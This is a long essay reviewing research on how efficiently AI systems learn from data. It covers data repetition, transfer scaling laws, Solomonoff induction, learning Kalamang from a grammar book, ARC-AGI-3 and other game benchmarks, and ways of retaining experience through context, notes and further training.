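Two old techniques helped. One is weight decay, which keeps pulling the parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorisation. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times stronger than usual. The other is to train several models independently and average their predictions. These changes had the following effects on the loss:

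| Training method | Loss on new text |
|---|---|
| Repetition and larger networks, best setting | 3.75 |
| Stronger weight decay, extrapolated to an infinitely large network | 3.43 |
| Also averaging infinitely many such networks | 3.17 |

The usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17. That figure depends on extrapolation to infinity, but the usual method would still need 3.75 times as much text to match a real group of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. By the researchers' rule of thumb, each of the five models would go through the text 16 times, so training the group would take 80 times as much compute as training one such model on a single pass through the text.

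Most of the extra computation is needed only during training. Kim and colleagues used a group of eight models to generate text, then trained a single model on both the generated and the original text. The new model was an eighth of the group's size but kept 83 per cent of the group's advantage.

They also tried this on a pre-trained model, which is closer to a human-level AI learning a new subject. They trained eight copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens from a collection of mathematical text. The copies averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 per cent for one model trained in the usual way on all 73 billion tokens of the collection. This may not have saved any compute, because eight copies that each go through the text three times process 96 billion tokens in all.

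Some of this improvement took almost no extra computation. With the usual settings, training on the 4 billion tokens produced a score of 30.6 per cent. Updating the parameters after smaller batches of text raised the score to 34.5 per cent without additional training tokens. That gain was almost two-fifths of the total improvement. Developers who have plenty of text have had little reason to look for settings that suit small amounts of it.

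Xu and colleagues combined strong weight decay with randomly hiding parts of the input, so that the model couldn't rely on memorised details. They trained it on both the damaged and the complete version. This helped about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text, but the model had to process each batch twice. On one test of yes-or-no questions, the score rose from 45 to 55 per cent, but guessing would score 50.

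For models trained from scratch, a public competition that allows 100 million tokens and unlimited compute has produced a larger saving in data than Kim and colleagues did. According to Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a group of ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each, trained on those tokens, performed as well as a standard model trained on a billion. This again took more compute. Training all ten models for one pass through the text takes about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, roughly 36 times what a compute-optimal model would use on a billion tokens.

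A tenfold saving in data is substantial, given that models are estimated to need tens to hundreds of times more language data than people. But it would make 100 million tokens equivalent to only a billion, and the mechanism behind in-context learning appeared in earlier models after 2.5 billion to 5 billion. A lower loss also doesn't guarantee the mechanism will appear sooner.

Developers can also use a model to write new training text from existing text. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* describes one such method, synthetic bootstrapped pre-training, which Yang and colleagues published in 2025. They found pairs of related documents in a collection, trained a model to write one from the other, and then had it write new documents based on the whole collection. A model trained on both the original and the new documents has more chances to learn what different texts about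 the same idea have in common. The method achieved up to about 60 per cent of the improvement in question answering that came from 20 times as much original text. It required extra compute to find the pairs, train the writing model and generate the documents.

One technique seemed to save both data and compute. Before training a model on language, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained it on about 160 million tokens from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to a simple rule. Each example used a different rule, so the model had to infer the rule from the example. Its later uncertainty about real text was up to 6 per cent lower, and it reached a given level of uncertainty about 1.5 times as fast. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* used this as its example of an improvement that doesn't require more compute.

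That example has not held up well. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced the result in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, with an improvement of 5.4 per cent. They then changed the size of the random starting values in the part of the network that represents tokens. This improved the ordinary model by 9 per cent, and the advantage of the cellular automata disappeared. When they held total compute fixed, spending some of it on artificial patterns never gave lower loss than spending all of it on real text, even when that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens.

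Artificial patterns did help when Stern and colleagues used extra computation to train a model on them and the model had only 50 million or 100 million tokens of real text. The patterns included cellular automata and sequences of nested brackets, which are structured somewhat like clauses inside a sentence. By a billion tokens of real text, the benefit was gone under the best starting values. This suggests that brief training on abstract patterns can give a model a useful prior when it has about as much text as a child, but that acquiring the prior takes extra compute. The models also lost their skill with the patterns once ordinary training began, unless the researchers kept mixing patterns into the text.

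With these techniques, developers have mostly used more compute to reduce the data they need. The exceptions are better settings, such as smaller batches and starting values, which require almost no extra compute, but developers can improve these settings only so far.

### Better learners or better lessons?

Training a model to a given level also takes much less computation than it used to. The source of that progress matters because a better learning algorithm would help an AI in any new job, while better training text helps only with what the text covers.

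In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Jerry Han and Dwarkesh Patel tried to separate the effect of better text from the effect of better training recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of recipe and text, then tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At a budget of 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, the newest text reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The gains were mostly independent, so new text helped old recipes too.

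These factors measure compute, and the savings in data are smaller. If developers reduce parameters and tokens in equal proportion, a 12-fold cut in compute reduces tokens by a factor of about 3.5, and a 3.7-fold cut reduces them by a factor of about 1.9. Much of the improvement in the text came from filtering. The 2019 collection contained pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. For the 2025 collection, a trained program searched a much larger sweep of the internet and selected the text most likely to improve a model. A model may therefore train on less text because a filter has already processed far more.

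The experiments also used only about a fifty-millionth of the compute used for Grok 4. Han and Patel think that careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have spare capacity and can learn from mediocre text. They add that many design changes were valuable because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments can't show. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* likewise reports that new algorithms bring larger savings as compute grows. Algorithms' share of progress could therefore be considerably higher than the experiments suggest.

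Others also attribute much of the progress to data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress may come from better data, and that a few changes that matter more at larger scale may explain much of the rest. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) sees some signs that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more, such as new optimisers and the success of reinforcement learning. But he notes that reinforcement learning's success also depended partly on data, because pre-training had to make models good enough to earn some rewards before they could learn from them.

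Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, guesses that, apart from the adoption of the transformer, changes to the learning algorithm have reduced the compute needed for training by less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. Networks that use only some of their parameters for each token contributed a factor of two or three, and five other well-known improvements together contributed a factor of less than 1.5.

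Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small open model that cost $73 to train and matches GPT-2, a 2019 model that cost about $43,000. He suggests that this 600-fold saving might come from a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient use of the chips and 8 from better data. He chose these factors to show that his account could fit the total, so they aren't independent evidence for it. He also says he wrote the essay quickly and has no experience of training language models.

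Byrnes takes this history as weak support for the view that researchers soon get close to the best efficiency a given approach allows. He likewise expects that a new kind of AI, once discovered, would need little further work to become efficient. The history also suggests that gradual improvements to transformers won't make them learn from as little data as people do any time soon. We can't infer from either conclusion how hard it will be to discover a different algorithm.

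If better text explains most of the progress, an AI could reach human-level performance without having become a much better learner. In a new job, it would benefit from selected material only if a person or an AI had selected it. Patel argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that the improvements in text came mainly from better filters and synthetic data, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. Automated researchers could therefore test many ways of preparing data. But filtering requires a large supply of text, and there may be only a few pages on the customs of one laboratory or the habits of one client.

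## How far does earlier learning reduce the data a new skill needs?

A learner that already knows most of what a job requires can learn the rest from only a few pages of material. The argument for fast learning assumes that a human-level AI would start each new job with that much knowledge and need to learn only the details its training had left out.

Earlier knowledge makes the word "zebra" easy for a child to learn. Suppose a parent at the zoo points and says "zebra". The word could mean the animal, its stripes, its tail or anything behind a fence. If a learner considers a million meanings equally likely, and each example rules out half of the remaining meanings, it needs about 20 examples. A child who assumes that a new word probably names a kind of animal may have only four serious candidates, and then needs two examples.

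In this simple case, the number of examples a learner needs is about

log<sub>2</sub>(1 / w)

where w is the probability that it gave the right answer at the start. A good prior saves examples because it makes w large. A bad one has the opposite effect. If the parent did mean the fence, and the child had thought the chance of that was one in a billion, the child would need 30 examples, more than a learner with no assumptions at all.

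### The best possible predictor

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a predictor whose prior covers every pattern a computer can produce. It gives each program that could have generated the data a starting weight, which halves with each extra bit of length, so it favours simple explanations. It then discards programs that contradict the data and bases its next prediction on the weights of the rest.

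Solomonoff later proved a limit on how much this predictor can get wrong. In the form that *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives,

total expected error ≤ K × ln 2

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the data. The error of one prediction is the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities, added up over the possible next symbols. The total error is the sum of these errors over every prediction the predictor ever makes. If the shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the total can't exceed 693.

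The reason is easiest to see for a string of 0s and 1s that contains no randomness. Whenever the predictor guesses the wrong digit, programs with at least half of the remaining weight made the same mistake and are ruled out, so the correct program's share at least doubles. That share started at 2<sup>−1000</sup> or more and can't exceed 1, so it can double at most 1,000 times. The predictor can therefore be wrong at most 1,000 times, even if the string goes on forever.

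Earlier learning leaves less of the program to find. The *Treatise* gives the example of someone who has drawn ten black balls from an urn. Their predictions will be the same whether they regard themselves as ten draws into one experiment or as starting a new one with a prior that favours black. Pre-training can give an AI a prior for a new job in the same way. If pre-training has already supplied 950 of the 1,000 bits, the ideal predictor will make at most 50 more mistakes.

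This guarantee is weak when the remaining program is long. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) says this weakness is well known and has contributed to scepticism about Solomonoff's method. If a client's habits follow no short rule, even the ideal predictor has to learn them one by one.

No real machine can reach the ideal, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and some run forever without producing the next symbol. No general method can identify all of these in advance. A computer can get gradually closer to the right weights, but it can't calculate how close it is. According to *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, practical approximations also learn considerably less from the same data.

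Computation would limit a learner even if it had enough data. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, compares learning to finding the shortest route through a few hundred cities. The map contains all the necessary information, but trying every route would take longer than the universe will last. The author admits the comparison is loose, since nobody has shown that discovering a law of physics is hard in this sense. The essay's main claim, which is more plausible, is that a learner can skip steps only by reusing what it or something else worked out earlier, as people do with a memorised multiplication table.

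A neural network can at best approximate the ideal predictor for the mix of tasks it was trained on. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how much extra error a small imperfection causes. The extra error is very small when averaged over the training mix, but on a rare task it can be about as large as the imperfection divided by the task's share of the mix. For example, if a network falls short of the ideal by an average of only 0.01 bits per sequence, and a task makes up a millionth of the mix, the ideal predictor's total error on that task is at most 14, but the network's could be in the thousands. This is a worst case, and Li and Teng think it helps explain why models with excellent average scores can fail badly on unusual tasks.

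One remedy is to train on more varied data. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) describes networks trained on the output of randomly generated programs, which exposes them to many kinds of pattern.

### How much data pre-training replaces

Researchers can measure the value of a prior by finding out how much data it saves. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained language models of many sizes to write code in the programming language Python. Some started from nothing, and others had first learned from English text. The researchers then worked out how much more Python a model without pre-training would need to do as well as a pre-trained model of the same size. When Python was scarce, the results fitted a simple law:

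D<sub>T</sub> = k × D<sub>F</sub><sup>a</sup> × N<sup>b</sup>

D<sub>T</sub> is the extra Python that pre-training was worth and D<sub>F</sub> is the Python used for fine-tuning, both in characters. N is the number of parameters. For transfer from English text to Python, k was 19,000, a was 0.18 and b was 0.38. A model with a billion parameters and a million characters of Python gets

D<sub>T</sub> = 19,000 × (10<sup>6</sup>)<sup>0.18</sup> × (10<sup>9</sup>)<sup>0.38</sup> ≈ 19,000 × 12 × 2,630 ≈ 600 million characters

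Pre-training made each character of Python as useful as about 600 characters would be without it. That figure falls to about 90 with ten million characters of Python, so pre-training helps most when examples are scarcest. A model with ten times as many parameters gains 2.4 times as much from pre-training.

Pre-training reduced the amount of Python needed in this example, but it used about 24 billion characters of text, or roughly 40 for each character of Python it replaced. That trade is worthwhile if text is plentiful and one round of pre-training helps with many later skills.

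In this early work, Hernandez and colleagues tested only transfer to Python, and they hadn't tuned their settings for code or for small datasets. They also found that when small models had plenty of Python data, those pre-trained on English ended up worse than those trained from scratch. The researchers called this ossification and compared it to an athlete who picks up bad habits before proper training begins.

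Later work shows that the benefit depends heavily on the subject. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on five small datasets, starting from 15 different points in its pre-training. He fitted the results to

L = (A / p<sup>α</sup> + G) / f<sup>β</sup> + E

where L is the loss, p the amount of pre-training, f the amount of fine-tuning data and E the loss that no amount of training can remove. G, the "transfer gap", is the part that remains for fine-tuning even after unlimited pre-training. It was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers, 1.31 for a statistics textbook and 2.57 for an encyclopedia of invented people in an invented world. For the encyclopedia, halving the removable loss would take about 280 times as much fine-tuning data.

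An AI that has "only the details" left to learn may still have a lot to learn. The encyclopedia was in ordinary English, so the model needed no new skill, but it couldn't work out from other reading where an invented person was born. A company's files also contain thousands of such facts, and an AI has to read them or be told them, however good its prior is.

The transfer gap depends on more than how different two subjects are. A cat's genome had a gap of 0.55, less than half the textbook's, although DNA is very different from English. Barnett's explanation is that the model could find little structure in the genome, so it learned little from fine-tuning.

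*Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) extends this work to images. It reports that the amount of pre-training data affected later performance most, followed by model size, while the amount of fine-tuning data had a comparatively modest effect. The first fine-tuning examples may also help less than a simple law suggests. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), a survey, describes a revised law in which performance improves slowly at first, then steadily. The mathematical theory is still incomplete. Shabanzadeh and Wu (2026), in *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*, point out that the earlier work they discuss didn't establish when transfer makes error fall at a faster rate than training on one dataset alone.

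### Learning a language from a book

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, but a model can also learn from material in its input, much as a new employee often has to start from a manual and a few examples. Tanzer and colleagues tested this with Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua that has almost no written texts. They gave language models a 500-page grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences, and asked them to translate new sentences. The models did fairly well, but worse than a person who didn't speak Kalamang and had the same materials.

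This looked like evidence that models could learn from explanations. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, checked by splitting the book into its translated examples and its explanations of grammar. They tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and scored its translations from 0 to 100 by their overlap with correct ones:

| Material in the input | Into Kalamang | Into English |
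|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book's text but account for nearly all of the benefit. The whole book did slightly better than the examples alone for translation into Kalamang, which Aycock and colleagues attribute to its additional Kalamang words rather than its grammar lessons. They also fine-tuned a small translation model on the examples, which took an hour on one graphics chip. The model scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book.

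People generally learn such tasks better when someone explains the examples, so Aycock and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models learn differently. However, a grammar written for linguists is hard for anyone to learn from. When the researchers replaced the explanations with a standardised list of the language's features, such as its word order, Gemini became slightly better at telling correct sentences from scrambled ones.

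Newer models can follow a grammar when it consists of exact rules. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, invented pairs of languages that no model could have seen in training. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the complete rules and vocabulary but no example translations, and counted only perfect translations as correct. GPT-5 was almost always right with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Its accuracy dropped sharply as the number of rules approached several thousand, about as many as a human language needs.

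GPT-5 had no particular trouble with unfamiliar word order, even when the object came first and the subject last, an order found in fewer than 1 per cent of the world's languages. But it did worse when the target language used Cyrillic letters, worse still with Hebrew letters, and very badly when the Hebrew included vowel marks. The models' most common mistakes were choosing the wrong word, inventing one, or leaving a word untranslated. These are mostly failures to look things up reliably in a long input, and a model with a search tool might avoid many of them. But changing the script doesn't change the grammar, so the worse results with Cyrillic and Hebrew letters suggest that the model's ability to apply rules depended partly on how familiar the material looked.

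### New games in a few minutes

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent is the clearest example of a trained system that learns new tasks about as fast as people do. According to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), it acts in a simulated three-dimensional world where each task has its own rules, some of them hidden. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they touch. The agent has to discover the useful combinations by experiment, over several trials of 10 to 40 seconds each. It remembers earlier trials of a task, but its parameters stay fixed.

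The researchers compared the agent with human players on 30 new hand-designed tasks. Over up to 13 trials, lasting less than nine minutes in total, the agent's typical score rose about as steeply as the players' did. The agent tried different combinations until it found one that worked, then carried it out more efficiently. The players reported delays in the controls, which may have lowered their scores, but the delays matter less for the rate of improvement.

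The agent could learn each new task in minutes because long training had taught it how to learn tasks of that kind. It trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. If each step is one of the agent's observations, at 7.5 a second, that is more than 400 years of play. An AI can therefore have poor sample efficiency in training and human-level sample efficiency afterwards, at least within one family of tasks.

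People could solve a few tasks that the agent couldn't. One required using an object as a tool to move another, a situation that was extremely rare in training. Li and Teng's theory predicts this kind of failure. More varied training also helped. Agents that trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks did better than agents that trained on a pool of 200 million, especially on the tasks they found hardest.

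### Near and far transfer

Near transfer means combining things a learner already knows in a new way, while far transfer requires something that its training rarely or never contained. Language models are often quick at near transfer. According to *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, a leading model often picks up a new notation from one example, uses an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once, and adopts a project's coding conventions within a session. A new notation is easy for a model to learn if its training included thousands of others.

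An experiment with small models shows that the same training can help near transfer and harm far transfer. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained models to translate with dictionary entries, sample sentences and, where available, grammar passages in the input. Much of the training material was in varieties of Romansh, a language spoken in Switzerland. They compared fine-tuning on correct translations with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for translations close to the correct one. The table shows average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a model with 4 billion parameters.

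| Training | Romansh varieties in the training | Other Romansh varieties | Five languages from other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pre-training | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

Fine-tuning gave the best scores on Romansh, including varieties the model hadn't trained on. But it halved the score on unrelated languages, possibly because the model had become worse at using a dictionary. Reinforcement learning improved scores in all three cases. Scores are only comparable within a column, because the Romansh tests were translations into German and the others were from English. Even so, the experiment shows that success on closely related tasks can hide a loss of general ability, and that the training method affects how far a skill carries over.

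The Python experiments also suggest that pre-training helps less when its data is less similar to Python. In the worked example, pre-training was equivalent to about 2.1 billion characters of Python when half of the data was code in other programming languages, compared with 600 million for English text alone. This difference may seem small, given how much more a language like Java resembles Python than English does. Hernandez and colleagues had also expected a larger benefit.

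Some knowledge carries over surprisingly far. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* cites evidence that GPT-2, a text-trained model, can recognise images reasonably well with most of its parameters unchanged, and concludes that some of the structure a model learns from language is also useful for vision. But nobody can reliably measure the distance between two tasks in advance, as the cat genome shows. Researchers often call a task distant only after a model has failed at it, which makes any general law about distance hard to test.

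### Does a new job involve only new details?

Li and Teng's theory gives one way to think about a change of job. Suppose no kind of task is more than C times as common in the new job as it was in training. The network's total error, averaged over the new tasks, is then at most of the order of

log<sub>2</sub>C + C × η

where η is the network's original shortfall from the ideal predictor. If η is 0.01 bits, as before, and C is 100, the total is only about 8. An accountant's work at a new firm probably fits this description. The firm may have far more invoices from one industry than the training data did, but the AI has seen invoices, ledgers and tax rules many times before. It would mainly need the firm's own facts and habits, much as a human accountant would.

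The premise is less reliable for work that was almost absent from the training. A laboratory might develop a new technique that depends on how a sample feels when it is ready, with no written description and few recordings. A broad prior could help an AI plan the experiments and understand the chemistry, but the AI might still need a lot of practice at judging the feel of the sample. We can't estimate how much from the transfer law or the language tests.

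The evidence therefore supports the premise for jobs that combine familiar skills in new ways, as long as someone supplies the missing facts and the AI can find them when needed. But most of the quick learning in these experiments lasted only while the material stayed in the model's input or memory, so it isn't evidence of lasting learning.

Most existing office jobs may well be of the familiar kind, but partly because so many people have written about them. A job that nobody has done before would lack that advantage.

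## How well do present AI systems learn from new experience?

The best AI models of late 2026 can solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations, but there are many ordinary jobs they can't take over. In November, Patel said that OpenAI's GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". (These problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million reward.) He thinks models are still worse than people at almost everything, and do best where software can check their results.

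*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives two conditions under which reasoning models can automate a field: their training must cover the field well, and the field must have an exact measure of success. Mathematics meets both, the second because a proof is either valid or not. Video editing has no such measure, because an editor has to learn what one employer likes, often from vague remarks about earlier cuts.

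AI already does some of the editing on Patel's interviews, though he still has human editors. A sponsor's message in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes an AI agent that matches his notes on a rough cut to the right moments in the interview, then suggests edits based on a file of his preferences.

This contrast doesn't prove that models learn slowly. A model might fail as an editor because it follows video poorly or uses the software badly. Unfamiliar games give better evidence because researchers can measure how much experience each player needs.

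### Counting moves in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

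The foundation recruited 486 members of the public and had ten people try each candidate game. It kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. So the often-repeated claim that people can solve 100 per cent of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

For each level that an AI completes, the score is roughly

(h / a)<sup>2</sup>

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI took. If people need 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25 per cent and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. Thinking is free, because only actions that affect the game count.

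Scores rose from almost nothing to the maximum within eight months, according to the foundation's paper and ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
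| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in one set of runs, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. The baseline was the median among people who completed the level, so it left out everyone who gave up. Before the launch, the organisers had expected that an AI might instead need far more exploration than a person, even when it solved a game.

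Astra used experience efficiently, but it was expensive. Its best run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game if it played each of the 55 games in the test set once. The human testers cost about $13 per game attempted.

Fast learning of this kind isn't yet common among AI models. Inkling 2 Small, which the company Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7 per cent on the foundation's previous test, in which each puzzle comes with worked examples, but only 2.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The model is evidently much better at inferring a rule from examples it is given than at finding the right examples by experiment.

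### Learning or preparation?

High scores could also reflect preparation. A developer can have a model invent puzzles like those in a test, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, the model has little left to learn during the test. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier tests, intentionally or not. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the tests' numbering of colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it which number meant which colour.

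ARC-AGI-3 therefore has only 25 public games, and its hidden games are deliberately different. Two games counted as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. These measures make it harder to prepare for particular games, but developers can still train on exploratory puzzles in general.

A second dispute concerns the harness, the software that shows a model the game and controls what it can keep between moves. In ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra could keep only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7 per cent. With OpenAI's own settings, which also preserved its hidden reasoning, it scored 99.9 per cent. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) bases the claim in its title on this difference.

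That conclusion is too strong. The settings contained no knowledge of the games, and people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use but rejects harnesses built for the test. Even 62.7 per cent was more than twice what any model had scored on the standard harness before September.

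Purpose-built harnesses deserve more suspicion, because one of them raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but left it at 0 on another. In July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) described a harness in which models write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions and plan with it. Claude models using it reached 99 per cent on the public games without any change to their parameters. The public games are easier, and the researchers replayed low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better score. Still, the result suggests that models already had much of the necessary ability before September but used it only when the harness required it.

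For a forecast about new jobs, it matters little whether the AI learned the rules or nearly knew them already if the job resembles its training as closely as the games do, but it matters a great deal if the job doesn't. ARC Prize says that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and doesn't regard Astra as AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) was impressed that the model builds symbolic descriptions of its surroundings, but said the key unknown is how robust that ability is.

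### Games where common sense misleads

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 20 text games with hidden rules that often defy common sense, which limits the value of prior knowledge. In one game, working hard doesn't help the player get promoted, but stealing a colleague's lunch does. Players repeat each game five or ten times, and in half of the games the characters or layout change between attempts while the rules stay the same. The models' parameters stay fixed throughout.

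The table gives scores on a common scale. The last column shows how many points a player's score tended to rise with each attempt.

| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt | Rise per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.3 |
| Five best people, averaged | 75.1 | 47.1 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 5.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 6.3 |
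| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 1.8 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the top people reached higher peaks than any model, but they chose those people afterwards for their peak scores, which favours the humans. Opus 5.5 had a better peak than the average of the five best people, and a better average than the best person. Opus 5.5 and Astra also both improved faster than the group of five. The best models therefore learn these games about as fast as strong human players.

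The records of play still show that people tried more varied strategies and repeated themselves less than models did. Models sometimes found a strategy that partly worked and stopped looking for a better one. They could also learn a rule without using it well. In a game about a haunted inn, a model worked out which rooms were safe for which guests but failed to plan ahead, so a later guest had no safe room.

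*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared how reasoning models and 32 people learned simple video games. The models received a written description of each screen, with the objects' names hidden, and some general hints about such games. The better models needed about as many steps as people to win a new level for the first time, while programs trained from scratch by reinforcement learning needed orders of magnitude more. This comparison includes only levels that a player won. People won 75 per cent of the levels and the best model won 65 per cent.

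After the first win, people became much quicker and needed a median of 32 steps to win the same level again. The models needed 45 to 88. Some of them replayed their first winning route exactly, even though their reasoning already included a shorter one.

*PlayTrain* (2026) separately tested the older method of learning, reinforcement learning, on eight small games. In six of them, the programs matched what people scored in 100 seconds of play, after a million steps in one game and 81 million in another. If the games run at 30 steps a second, these are about 330 and 27,000 times as much play as the people had.

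Patel still lists how quickly people master unfamiliar video games among the main differences between people and AI. The evidence from late 2026 is against him on turn-based puzzles that a model can read as text or a simple grid, but he may still be right about fast, visually rich games. In February, *AI GameStore* (2026) found that models mostly reached 10 to 30 per cent of the median person's score on games where they made any progress, and took 12 to 18 times as long. Those models are now old, but in a November test of visual play in *Game2Player* (2026), the strongest commercial models still got only about 60 per cent of the way through the tasks.

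### Keeping experience in the input

These games last minutes, while a job lasts years. To benefit from experience at work, a model has to retain it, and the three main ways to do so are a long input, written notes and changes to its parameters.

The simplest way for a language model to retain new experience is to keep all of it in the input. The model can use any earlier part of its input when it produces the next token, so the original evidence stays available if it has to revise a conclusion. But space is limited, and once the input is full, something has to be removed. An ARC-AGI-3 screen has 4,096 cells, so at one token per cell, a million-token input would hold only about 240 screens. The model would also have to process this long record repeatedly.

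What is removed from a model's context makes a large difference to how well it learns from new experience. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose to 38.3 per cent after two changes. The first kept the model's reasoning between moves, and the second made the model summarise old material when its context window filled up. The standard harness had deleted the reasoning after every move and cut off the old material, which made the model seem unable to learn.

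### Keeping notes

Notes take far less space, and a person can read and correct them. Astra wrote its notes in a dense shorthand it invented, which recorded the positions of objects, the state of each mechanism and its next moves. But it did much worse with notes alone than with its full reasoning preserved, because notes leave out whatever their writer didn't expect to need.

Notes can also preserve mistakes. In one of Li and colleagues' games, players combine ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, a note-taking system generated advice to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. The Chinese model Kimi K3 did better with the complete record of earlier attempts than with any of four methods that distilled the record into lessons or routines. But with Claude Opus 5, the best of those methods reached a peak score of 66.1, compared with 60.9 for the complete record.

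Both models did even better when they could choose how to use their records. Opus 5 scored 74.5 in a general-purpose coding harness with files and a command line, where it could reread earlier feedback, run a calculation or check a plan whenever something unexpected happened.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) shows how well an openly available model can perform when it keeps notes in files. Each agent recorded the rules it had confirmed, the ideas it had ruled out and any scripts worth reusing, and could still read these notes after its input had filled up and been cleared. Nobody trained the model on the test games. The system scored 75.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3's public competition ranking, using one graphics chip for nine hours.

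These systems come close to learning on the job for tasks of this length. Over years, though, the files would grow so large that the right note would be hard to find. Some skills are also hard to put into words. A person can't learn to ride a bicycle from notes, and a model may have the same difficulty learning to time a cut or recognize a diseased cell.

### Changing the parameters

Further training avoids the limit on space because nothing has to stay in the input. Entrants in the earlier ARC competitions relied on it, briefly training a model on the few examples that came with a puzzle before it answered. In 2024 this method achieved a record 53.5 per cent on the first ARC test. However, the changes to the model only had to help with the puzzles at hand and didn't have to last.

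Lasting changes to a network can make it forget what it learned earlier, because it stores many skills in the same parameters. Training on a new client's files adjusts whichever parameters reduce the error on those files, even if this worsens the model's French or its knowledge of tax law. The traditional remedy is to mix old material into the new training. This works, but it takes more compute as the amount to protect grows.

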